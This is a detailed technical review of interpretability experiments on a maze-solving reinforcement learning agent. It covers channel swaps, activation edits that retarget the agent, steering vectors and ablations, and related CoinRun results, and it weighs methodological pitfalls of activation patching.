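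In reply to the comparison with the controls, they say they probably selected channels with an unusually large effect on the action probabilities. As evidence, they compare channel 55 with channel 52, which they picked at random. Replacing channel 52's values changes behaviour by just 0.06%, whichever donor the new values come from. Replacing channel 55's values has three times that effect in the same-cheese condition and five times in the random-cheese condition.

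This is a reasonable explanation of why 0.88% is larger than 0.60%, although it rests on one channel of each kind. It doesn't explain why the figure is well above zero. An influential channel can amplify a difference between the donor's activations and the target's, but if its values were exactly the same in both mazes, swapping them would do nothing.

One of two plausible sources for it is that the channels may carry other information that the network uses, such as the positions of nearby walls. Mini and colleagues accept a version of this in the paper's main text and conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through factors other than the cheese.

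The other possibility is that the swapped channels conflict with the rest. After a swap, the eleven channels contain traces of the donor maze's walls, while the other 117 contain the target's. This activation pattern is off-distribution, meaning the network would not produce it on any ordinary input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this as a general weakness of activation patching, because the copied value may be incompatible with its new context. Later layers might respond to the conflict even if, in ordinary runs, the wall information in these channels only duplicates that in other channels.

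An experimenter could separate the two by overwriting only part of each channel. Copying only the 25 to 100 activations that the cheese can reach would leave most of the target's background in place. If the same-cheese effect then nearly vanished, distant background values would be responsible for most of it. Copying only the background would test the opposite case directly. Either experiment would show how much of the 0.88% depends on the part of the channel where the cheese appears, though not whether the background matters in ordinary runs.

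Same-cheese swaps replace nearly all of the background values but changed behaviour little, so the team suspects that the negative values in channel 55 are mostly noise. The change is small, at 0.18%, but it is more than half of the 0.31% that the same channel produces when the donor's cheese can be anywhere.

### What the average hides

The average measure is hard to interpret partly because it weights every free square equally. Mini and colleagues describe it as total variation distance. At one square this is ½ Σ|p(a) − q(a)|, where p and q are the action probabilities before and after the swap. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other actions. The paper also calls the measure an average absolute difference, which would be 2.5 times smaller with five actions. Switching between the two definitions would rescale every figure in the table but would not change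 the ratios between figures.

Suppose a maze has 100 free squares, and a swap completely reverses the mouse's choice at the decision square but changes nothing elsewhere. The average change is just 1%, although the mouse ends up in a different part of the maze. A swap that shifts probabilities by 1% on every square gets the same score but hardly alters the mouse's route. The researchers themselves noted that the statistic cannot distinguish many slight changes from a large change at a few key squares.

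The same imaginary maze helps reconcile the two measures. If a swap only reversed choices at the decision square, reversal rates of 40% and 11% would give average changes of at most 0.40% and 0.11%. The difference of 0.29 percentage points is not far from the 0.38 in the table, so a small difference on the average measure is compatible with a large effect where the mouse has to choose. But most of the 0.88% average change in the same-cheese condition must then come from changes that do not reverse the choice at the decision square, either because they are too small or because they occur elsewhere.

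A reader of the forum post suggested weighting squares in this measure by how often the mouse visits them. The network's action probabilities and the maze together define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next square depends only on the current one. The reader proposed comparing the chain's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time spent on each square, with and without the swap. A dead end that the mouse almost never enters would then have almost no effect on the comparison.

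The proposal needs to compare where the mouse is likely to be after a fixed number of steps, such as the length of an ordinary episode, rather than in the long run. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, and the network gives every action some probability, so a mouse with unlimited time would eventually reach the cheese in any maze. If the chain stops there, its long-run distribution is the same before and after the swap.

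Even a weighted average would compare complete sets of action probabilities, which is stricter than the usual practice in causal scrubbing. Redwood Research comptares average performance instead, arguing that matching the full distribution of outputs would require a hypothesis to explain the network's noise as well. The closest equivalent for the maze would be the probability of reaching the cheese. A same-cheese swap would then count as a success if it changed the action probabilities but not the probability of reaching the cheese.

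*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a reported patching effect is an average over a population of intervention tests, so it depends on what the population contains. For the maze swaps, the population includes the target mazes, the donors, the squares and the control channels. The decision-square measure is the better guide to whether the channels influence where the mouse goes, because it covers the places where the cheese's location should matter most. The 30-maze average covers mostly corridors, where a competent mouse has little to decide. But the researchers reported the control channels only for the 30-maze average, so it is unknown how often swapping eleven arbitrary channels reverses the choice at a decision square, or whether 11% is high or low.

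The sample for the average measure is also small. The published averages have no error bars, and their reliability depends on how much the contrast varies from maze to maze. With 30 mazes, a contrast of 0.38 points is at least two standard errors from zero only if its standard deviation across mazes is about one point or less. That may well be true, since the effects are only about one point in size, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm it. The control contrast of −0.06 could easily be zero.

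### Moving the signal or erasing it

The paper doesn't compare either measure with the effect of physically moving the cheese. The researchers could have put the target's cheese where the donor's was, run the unaltered network, and counted how often the most likely action changed. It would not change every time, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the mouse may already be heading for the corner and ignore the cheese in both places. Swapping the eleven channels changed the action in 40% of cases, which would be nearly the whole effect if moving real cheese changed it in 45% of cases, but about half if moving it did so in 80%. The paper does test real cheese in other places, but as a comparison for direct edits, and that test measures the probability of following a path.

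Without such a rate, the 40% might only show that a swap erases the original cheese signal without supplying a usable new one. The unaltered mouse takes the cheese in about seven of every ten mazes with a decision square, so a mouse that stopped noticing the cheese would change course in many of them, usually towards the top-right corner.

The example mazes in the paper do little to rule out the possibility that a swap only erases the original cheese signal. For three mazes of each size, Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from donors with cheese in the top-right corner and from donors with cheese in the bottom-right corner. After most of the bottom-right swaps, the mouse went to the top right. This fits their hypothesis, because the mouse also tends to ignore real cheese far from the top-right corner, but erasure would produce the same result. The top-right swaps don't settle the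 question either, since the mouse would go there whether it was following the new signal or had lost the old one. The best examples use donors whose cheese is in neither corner but is close enough to attract the mouse. In one such example, from the forum post, swapping only channels 42, 55, 77 and 88 turned the mouse towards the donor's cheese. Direct edits, which let the experimenter choose the target, give much more evidence of this kind.

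A reference rate would also require choosing donors carefully. About half the squares of a maze are wall, so the location of the donor's cheese will often be a wall in the target maze. Real cheese never appears inside a wall, so there is no ordinary maze to compare those swaps with.

### Better-matched controls

The simplest improvement would be to use many random sets of channels. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) does this for language models, requiring a candidate circuit to beat a chosen fraction of random circuits of the same size. For the maze network, a researcher could draw a thousand sets of eleven from the remaining 117 channels, calculate the contrast for each, and count how many reach +0.38 points. This would also show whether visual inspection had missed any relevant channels, because sets that included them would tend to have larger contrasts.

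Random sets still differ from the cheese-tracking channels in how much they influence behaviour, which the researchers discuss in their reply. A fairer control would use channels whose random-cheese swaps change behaviour by about 1.26%. If same-cheese swaps of those channels also changed it by about 1.26%, the drop to 0.88% would be specific to the cheese-tracking channels, without any need to correct for influence afterwards.

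If there are too few influential channels to build such a set, the researcher could instead disturb the eleven channels themselves by a comparable amount. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses this kind of control to measure how much of an effect any change of the same size at the same place would produce. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes a similar check on language models, with randomly generated activations in place of the real ones. In the maze, the researcher would measure how far a same-cheese donor shifts the eleven channels, then apply random shifts of equal size. If these changed behaviour by 0.88% or more, the researcher would not need to suppose that the network reads wall positions from the channels.

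The choice of donors matters at least as much. A random-cheese donor differs from the target in its walls, size and cheese position, and usually in its mouse position too. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way. The cleanest donor is the target maze with only the cheese moved to another free square. Any effect of swapping from this donor must come from the cheese. Further donors could change only the walls, or only the mouse's position, to show how much each contributes to the 0.88%. The cheese-only donor would also supply the missing reference, because it is the maze in which the cheese has really moved. The researcher could run the unaltered network on it and count how often the swapped network prefers the same action.

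## Writing a new target into the network

The swaps between mazes did not show whether the mouse follows the donor's cheese or has only lost track of its own. A direct edit tests this better because the experimenter chooses the target. In this method, called retargeting, researchers change an agent's activations so that it heads for the chosen target.

### Changing one activation

Turner suspected that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. Mini and colleagues tested this as follows:

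1. Pick a target square and find the matching position in the channel's 16×16 grid.
2. Run the network on the maze as far as the edited layer, and set the activation at that position to +5.5.
3. Let the network finish its computation, and choose the mouse's move from the resulting probabilities.
4. Repeat the edit at every later step.

This changes one activation out of 32,768. If the maze contains cheese, the cheese-tracking channels still respond to it, so the edit competes with the signal from the real cheese. In several published examples, the mouse ignores the cheese and walks to the target. The team chose +5.5 after trying a range of strengths on a single maze.

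In the forum post, Mini and colleagues report that the edit works reliably when the target is in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. In the maze they used for tuning, it worked well in the top half and less well in the bottom half. They also edited all eleven channels in three random mazes, not selected for good results, and the edit worked poorly in one. When a reader asked how often an edit could send the mouse to these corners of the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, with roughly eleven edited activations, but had not calculated the rates.

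The hypothesis predicts this uneven success across locations, because the mouse also tends to ignore real cheese far from the top-right corner. An edit that attracted the mouse equally strongly everywhere would be harder to explain.

Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects only certain parts of the maze. Retargeting worked about as well when the rest of channel 55 was smoothed out as the target was written in. The mouse also became slightly less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the smoothing wiped out the channel's response to it. The edit therefore doesn't seem to depend on the details of the channel's background values.

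### The path probability

To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. The shortest path from the start s₀ to the target sₜ consists of actions a₀ to aₜ₋₁. The measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of those actions:

P(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Suppose the target is four steps away, and the network gives the correct actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product, 0.29, is the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target. The fourth root of the product is 0.73. Taking the root makes scores for near and distant targets comparable, because a path of any length scores 0.73 if every step has a probability of 0.73.

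The scores can make the results look better than they are. At 0.73 per step, the chance of walking straight to the target is 29% over four steps but only about 0.2% over twenty. The mean can also hide a failure at a crucial square. If the mouse makes the crucial turn with probability 0.05 and each of the other nineteen steps with probability 0.95, the path still scores 0.82.

In another respect the measure is too strict, because it counts staying put as failure. A mouse that stays put 27% of the time and otherwise always moves correctly also scores 0.73, but it is certain to arrive eventually. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing edits than for estimating how often the mouse reaches the target.

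### One channel, eleven channels and real cheese

For the main comparison, the team removed the cheese from the mazes, aimed the edit at each free square in turn, and calculated the path probability for that square. On 13×13 mazes, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. In the eleven-channel edit, they set one activation per channel to +1.0, so the improvement does not come from a larger value in any one channel.

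The difference compounds over a path. If every step on a twenty-step path had these probabilities, the mouse would be about four times as likely to walk straight to the target with the eleven-channel edit as with the other edit. But the comparison doesn't show how much each channel contributes, because the two edits differ in strength as well as in the number of channels.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that a component's effect may change once another component has changed, and that patching one component at a time generally cannot detect this. They propose measuring one component's effect before and after changing the other. They did this for two connected components of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Changing the upstream component altered the downstream component's effect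 by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. For the maze, a researcher could measure the effect of editing channel 55 once with the other ten channels unedited and once with them already aimed at the target.

Removing the cheese also rules out erasure, since an edit can't attract the mouse by erasing a cheese signal if there is no cheese. Mini and colleagues edited seven channels that they called effective, then divided each square's path probability after the edit by its path probability in the unedited network. They grouped the squares by their distance from the direct path between the start and the top-right corner. The edit raised the probability at every distance. Making the mouse move more randomly would instead lower the probabilities of squares on the direct path.

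The absolute values still fell as the target moved away from that path, and were lower in larger mazes. Estimates for the most distant squares are noisier because only large mazes have squares that far away.

Another control would be to aim the edit at one square and measure the path probability for a different one. If the edit writes in a location, the probability should increase most for the targeted square.

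None of the edits worked as well as placing real cheese on the target square. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. Real cheese changes everything in the network that depends on the cheese, whereas an edit changes only the chosen channels. The edits may have fallen short because those channels don't carry all the information about the cheese, because the edits didn't reproduce what real cheese does to them, or both.

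The second condition is doubtful, however, because real cheese produces a pattern of values around its position in each channel, and the edit replaces this pattern with one number. The crudeness of the edit could explain part of the gap.

A more faithful copy would distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher would run the network with real cheese on the target and the mouse on its current square, then copy the eleven channels' activations into a run without cheese. If the mouse were still less attracted to the target than it is with real cheese there, the rest of the attraction would have to come from the other 117 channels. Copying all 128 channels would reproduce the effect of real cheese exactly, because everything later layers receive passes through this layer.

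### When a patch works for the wrong reason

The main objection to these edits is that they may work through a mechanism the network does not normally use. Real cheese raises values in all eleven channels, but the single-activation edit puts an isolated high value in channel 55 while the other ten channels indicate no cheese, or cheese somewhere else. If later layers responded unusually to this off-distribution combination, the mouse might still walk to the target, but the experiment would be misleading about how the network finds real cheese.

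In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a small network in which something like this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero.

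Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ in equal parts also changes the output to 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the original run and (5, 0, 5) in the donor run, so the runs differ along this direction only because of h₁. The patch nevertheless raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which the patch achieves by activating h₂, a unit that is never active when the network runs normally.

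Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found an example in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to represent the order of the names, and patched along it to make the model prefer the wrong name.

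They did this in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also did it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
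|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, which suggests that the model really uses this direction. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears when the researchers remove the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so an effective direction doesn't have to reflect anything the layer has learned.

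### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's activations, which interpretability methods ought to find. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects correct explanations. In the small network, for example, h₃ is plainly the correct direction, but when they removed the part of it that cannot affect the output and patched along the rest, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

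That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and rescaling the shortened direction to that length gives the full output of 5. But the misleading combination of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has a single output and both directions reduce to the one direction that affects it. With either scaling, the test cannot distinguish a correct direction from a misleading one in this network.

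It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where up to 768 of the MLP layer's 3,072 dimensions can affect its output, so different directions do not all reduce to the same one. Wu and colleagues criticize that result for a different reason. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about 50%, but its answer stays the same.

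Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference halfway is important even if it can't reverse the answer alone. This is reasonable if the model uses the component, but the dispute is about whether it does.

The two groups disagree less about the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues changed the answer in 74.8% of cases by patching along a single direction there, and Wu and colleagues did so in about 70%. For convincing evidence, a researcher should therefore intervene where all the relevant information has to pass and not rely on a small shift in preference.

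The maze experiments do well on both counts because the edited layer is a bottleneck and the mouse often visibly changes course. Channel 55 also responds to cheese in ordinary runs, and setting it to zero makes the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese, so the channel is neither dormant nor disconnected. This rules out the trick in the small network, but the maze network might still respond unnaturally to a value of +5.5.

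### How interventions leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching individual activations can produce strange activation patterns even when every value comes from a real run. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius r around their average. The first may reach its maximum, r from the average, in one run, and the second may do so in another. Combining those values gives the point (r, r), which lies √2 × r from the centre and so outside the circle. Every such combination is natural only if the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

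The cheese-tracking channels all respond to the same piece of cheese, so a high value in channel 55 normally goes with high values in the others at the matching position. Replacing one channel's values with those from a donor maze breaks this link, just as writing in +5.5 does.

Grant and colleagues found that three popular kinds of intervention on real models, including distributed alignment search, also push activations outside their natural range. This doesn't affect the result if the unnatural part of the change lies in directions that later layers don't use. It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind.

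The ReLU function makes this easy, since a unit can stay at zero on every ordinary input and switch on only after an intervention. In one of their examples, a tiny network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero. The third unit outputs zero for all ordinary inputs. The researchers take the average difference between the activations for classes A and B, and add it to the activations for two class-B inputs. The network now assigns both inputs to class A, and its answers don't show that the two changes have different causes. One comes from a unit that class-A inputs normally activate, while the other comes entirely from the third unit.

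An unnatural change can also do nothing in one situation and cause an unrelated error in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in many contexts. The maze team did this to some extent, tuning the edit's strength on one maze and measuring its effect on 100.

The size of the edit also matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models how language models lose ability when a researcher adds a vector to their activations, and it assumes that stronger additions move the activations further from the region the model handles well. The team chose the value +5.5 for its effect on the mouse, and it could be well outside the range that real cheese produces. This would be less of a worry if weaker edits also attracted the mouse, just less strongly.

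The direction of a change to the activations matters as well as its size. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about days of the week. The average activations for the seven answers lie on a loop. When the researchers moved the activations along the loop, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two days, across the middle of the loop, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model predicting numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted curve much too wide by the time its mean reached 500.

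In the maze network, the natural way to move the cheese signal is to slide the whole pattern of high values across the grid. Interpolating linearly between the activations for two cheese positions would instead fade one pattern out while the other faded in, leaving a weak signal at both positions halfway through. Adding a high value to a maze that still contains cheese similarly creates two competing signals.

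### Checks that answer the objection

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that checking an intervention by how far the edited activations are from natural ones does not work well. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways designed to be inactive on every test prompt. After an intervention succeeded, they could switch a pathway off to see whether the success depended on it.

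They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a success that depended on a planted pathway above one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. On a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46. If anything, successes that used the planted pathways tended to look more natural where the intervention was made. Finding that +5.5 lies within channel 55's usual range would therefore be only partly reassuring.

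A better method is to test whether the effect depends on later neurons leaving their usual ranges. Liu and Chen recorded each later neuron's range in ordinary runs that gave the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More complex versions helped in some cases, but none was reliable.

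For the maze, the ordinary runs would be ones with real cheese on the target square. If the edited mouse still walked to the target while every later unit's activation stayed within its range from those runs, unusual activations in individual units could not explain the retargeting. A simpler version would list the units the edit switches on after each ReLU and check whether real cheese at the target switches on the same ones.

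The most direct check is to replace the invented values with activations from a real run. The researcher copies the eleven cheese-tracking channels from a run of the same maze with real cheese on the target, as in the test for missing circuits. The copied values are consistent with one another and have the right strength and shape, but they may still conflict with the other 117 channels. The researcher can therefore copy more channels in stages until all 128 come from the run with real cheese. If the mouse heads for the target from the first stage on, and the network's later activations increasingly resemble those of the run with real cheese, the original edit probably worked by the ordinary route.

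The chance of a hidden pathway depends partly on how hard the researchers searched for an effective intervention. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The highest share in an unmodified model was about 30%, on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only after the researchers had barred the search from the directions that carried most of the relevant information.

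The maze edit involved far less searching. Mini and colleagues chose the channels by looking at their response to cheese and then adjusted a single number, so they had little opportunity to find by accident a hidden pathway that leads the mouse to whichever square they choose. The resampling results also give the ordinary explanation some support. Replacing the activations of all eleven channels with those from mazes with the cheese elsewhere often changed the mouse's choice at the decision square, and this required no invented values.

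## Removing the goal signal

The edits that retarget the mouse show that changing the cheese-tracking channels is enough to change where it goes, but not that the mouse needs those channels to find real cheese. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how interpretability researchers often change a component, see behaviour change, and report finding "the" mechanism, although other pathways might do the same job. To find out whether an agent needs a component, researchers have to remove it.

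Removing a part of the network reveals less about what that part represents. Suppose one unit is active whenever there is cheese anywhere in the picture, and later layers steer towards cheese only when that unit is active. Zeroing either that unit or a record of the cheese's location would stop the mouse from seeking cheese, even though only the record represents where the cheese is.

### Zeroing channel 55

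Grietzer zeroed channel 55, which weakened cheese-seeking only slightly. He judged this from pictures of the action probabilities, so there is no number for the size of the effect.

Zero is a fairly mild replacement value here because the next ReLU already sets the channel's negative background to zero. Along the route through that ReLU, zeroing the channel removes only the positive values around the cheese.

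A weak effect is unsurprising, since ten other channels in the same layer also track the cheese. The network computes these channels in parallel, so removing the signal from channel 55 does not affect the signal in the other ten. Zeroing all eleven together would measure what the group contributes.

### The cheese vector

The team's earlier experiment removed the cheese's influence from all 128 channels at once. Let A(m, c, s) be the layer's activations when the maze has walls m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s. Write c = ∅ if there is no cheese, and s₀ for the starting square. The cheese vector is

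v = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀)

Mini and colleagues computed the vector v once per maze. At every later step, they replaced the activations A(m, c, s) with A(m, c, s) + αv, where α is −1 to subtract v and +1 to add it.

When the mouse is on the starting square, the subtraction trivially gives the activations for the same maze without cheese, A(m, c, s₀) − v = A(m, ∅, s₀). On any other square, it gives A(m, c, s) − A(m, c, s₀) + A(m, ∅, s₀). This equals A(m, ∅, s) only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse is, so the team did not consider the result certain in advance.

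However, the condition holds quite often. Each activation at this layer depends only on a nearby part of the picture. If that part contains the cheese but not the mouse, the mouse's movements don't affect the activation, and the subtraction removes the cheese's effect exactly. Errors can occur only in activations that depend on both the cheese and the mouse, whether the mouse is on its current square or its starting square. An object in the middle of the picture affects a block of about 10×10 activations, which is about sixteen squares wide, so objects farther apart than that, horizontally or vertically, don't affect any of the same activations.

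A successful subtraction is weaker evidence about goals than it seems, because the same method would hide a wall from the network if the researcher computed the vector from mazes with and without that wall.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of going back or staying put hardly changed. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of stepping towards the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

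To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, the team added random numbers about as large as the cheese vector's entries to the activations. The mouse then moved incoherently, whereas it still navigated well after the team subtracted the cheese vector. A closer control would also match the location of the disturbance. The cheese vector is zero for activations that the cheese cannot affect, so a researcher could shuffle its entries among the other activations and leave the rest of the grid unchanged.

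### Hiding the cheese in one place

Adding the vector had almost no effect. The team had first guessed that it represented a general motivation to seek cheese, but then adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it would then strengthen a signal that is already strong enough.

As this reading predicts, a vector from one maze also works in another maze with cheese in the same place. The vector from maze 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. It had no effect in maze 3. According to Mini and colleagues, vectors often transferred when the two cheese positions were within two squares of each other in each direction. Two squares is slightly more than the width of one activation, so the patterns would still largely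 overlap.

The successful transfer is better evidence than the test within a single maze, because the walls around the cheese are different and the arithmetic no longer guarantees that the cheese's contribution cancels. Like a same-cheese swap, the successful transfer suggests that this contribution depends mainly on where the cheese is. The failed transfer is less informative, because a vector from this layer could not contain a signal spread across the whole grid. If the network has a general motivation to seek cheese, it probably arises in later layers.

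Mini and colleagues also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The mouse behaved almost identically in both conditions in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but not a complete account. The discrepancies must come from activations that depend on both the mouse and the cheese, because ReLU and max-pooling can combine the two in ways that subtracting a fixed vector cannot undo.

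In a follow-up post, Turner tried the technique on the fourteen other maze networks, having predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on all of them except the n = 1 network, which has no cheese-seeking outside the corner to remove, although the n = 2 result was somewhat ambiguous. In the n = 6 network, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in maze 0, so the lack of effect from adding it does not hold for all of these networks.

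### The top-right vector

Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when a path leads all the way to the extreme corner. Turner used this to construct a second steering vector. He opened a corridor to the corner, giving new walls m′, and calculated

u = A(m′, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀)

The paper's main text has the two mazes in the opposite order in the formula, but its appendix and the post both use the order given here.

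Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner across the 100 mazes. In maze 0, the mouse normally settles well below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way there. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes. Adding half the vector in maze 0 had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one, but adding twenty times the vector made the mouse favour moving down or left.

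Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner could not explain why. One possible explanation also accounts for the cheese vector's asymmetry. Subtracting the cheese vector moves the activations towards those of a maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector moves them towards those of a maze with an open corridor. Both changes give the network something different to respond to. Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector only exaggerates what is already there, by strengthening the signal of visible cheese or removing a corridor that doesn't exist. If later layers respond little to such exaggeration, that would explain both asymmetries. The n = 6 network's response to cheese would then still have had room to increase.

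On the starting square, adding the vector gives exactly A(m′, c, s₀), the activations for the maze with the corridor. Far from the corner, adding it is also equivalent to redrawing the maze. The team suspected that the network tracks a "priority" for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it, but the network may simply be responding as if the maze had the corridor.

Transfer between mazes fits the idea that the vector marks a place. The vector from maze 0 also attracted the mouse to the top-right corner in maze 2. When Turner took a vector from the small maze 1 and added it in the larger maze 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle instead. Small mazes are padded with wall, so their top-right corner is nearer the middle of the picture.

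The two vectors also work together. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The team was surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other. This is less surprising if the cheese is far from the corner, because the vectors then change mostly different activations.

### A location signal and a direction signal

Removal has a different effect near the end of the network. Betley started with two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, differed greatly between them. Its activations summed to a high total when the path led up, and the same pattern appeared in random mazes with the cheese in its usual corner region. Betley found that strong activation of this channel sends the mouse up.

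This channel has high values only around the mouse, whereas channel 55 has them around the cheese. This suggests that this channel represents what to do at the mouse's square, while channel 55 represents a location elsewhere. Removing the two signals should also have different effects.

| Situation | After removing a cheese-location signal | After removing an "up" signal |
|---|---|---|
| The path to the cheese leads up | The mouse reaches the cheese less often | The mouse reaches the cheese less often |
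| The path to the cheese leads another way | The mouse reaches the cheese less often | The mouse may reach the cheese more often |
| There is no cheese | Behaviour stays the same | The mouse goes up less often |

Betley tested the middle row by zeroing channel 121 in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up. It found the cheese in 40% of the mazes with the channel intact and in 52% with the channel zeroed. In 15.7% of the mazes it found the cheese only with the channel zeroed, and in 3.5% only with the channel intact, a difference too large to be due to chance.

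If channel 121 carried the cheese's location, removing it should have made the mouse worse at finding the cheese. The result instead suggests that the channel promotes going up whether or not the cheese is there. This also helps explain goal misgeneralization, because a push towards the top of the maze was useful in training but became harmful when the cheese was elsewhere.

Channel 121 is one of several such channels. Channel 73 does nearly the same for moving right, and others seem to do so for down, left or a combination of directions. When Betley zeroed sixteen of the most important channels in one of the original mazes, the action probabilities changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Zero is also a less suitable replacement for some channels. Channel 121 is often close to zero in ordinary runs, but another channel in that layer always has values of about 20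 to 55, so setting that channel to zero creates an off-distribution activation.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Three years before the maze experiments, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, removed an agent's ability to detect chosen objects and measured the effect. They used a version of CoinRun in which the agent must avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach the coin. By estimating how much different activations contributed to the critic's value estimate, they found combinations of channels that responded to particular objects.

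Each combination is a direction v in the space of channel values. To remove it, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. P subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Each direction turned out to consist almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was close to zeroing that channel for the next layer. The cheese vector hides cheese in one place, but this edit applies at every position in the picture.

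They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused the agent to fail.

| Network | Failed because of a buzzsaw | Failed because of a left-moving enemy | Failed because of a right-moving enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

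The buzzsaw edit was highly selective, since it did not increase failures from enemies. The other edit also raised failures from right-moving enemies about eightfold. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so an agent that fails to notice one moving left may hit it after it turns around.

The last row shows how badly the agent does when it cannot see the object at all, a baseline that the channel 55 ablation lacks. The edit caused about 39% of the increase in buzzsaw failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. Further editing raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

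### When removal has little effect

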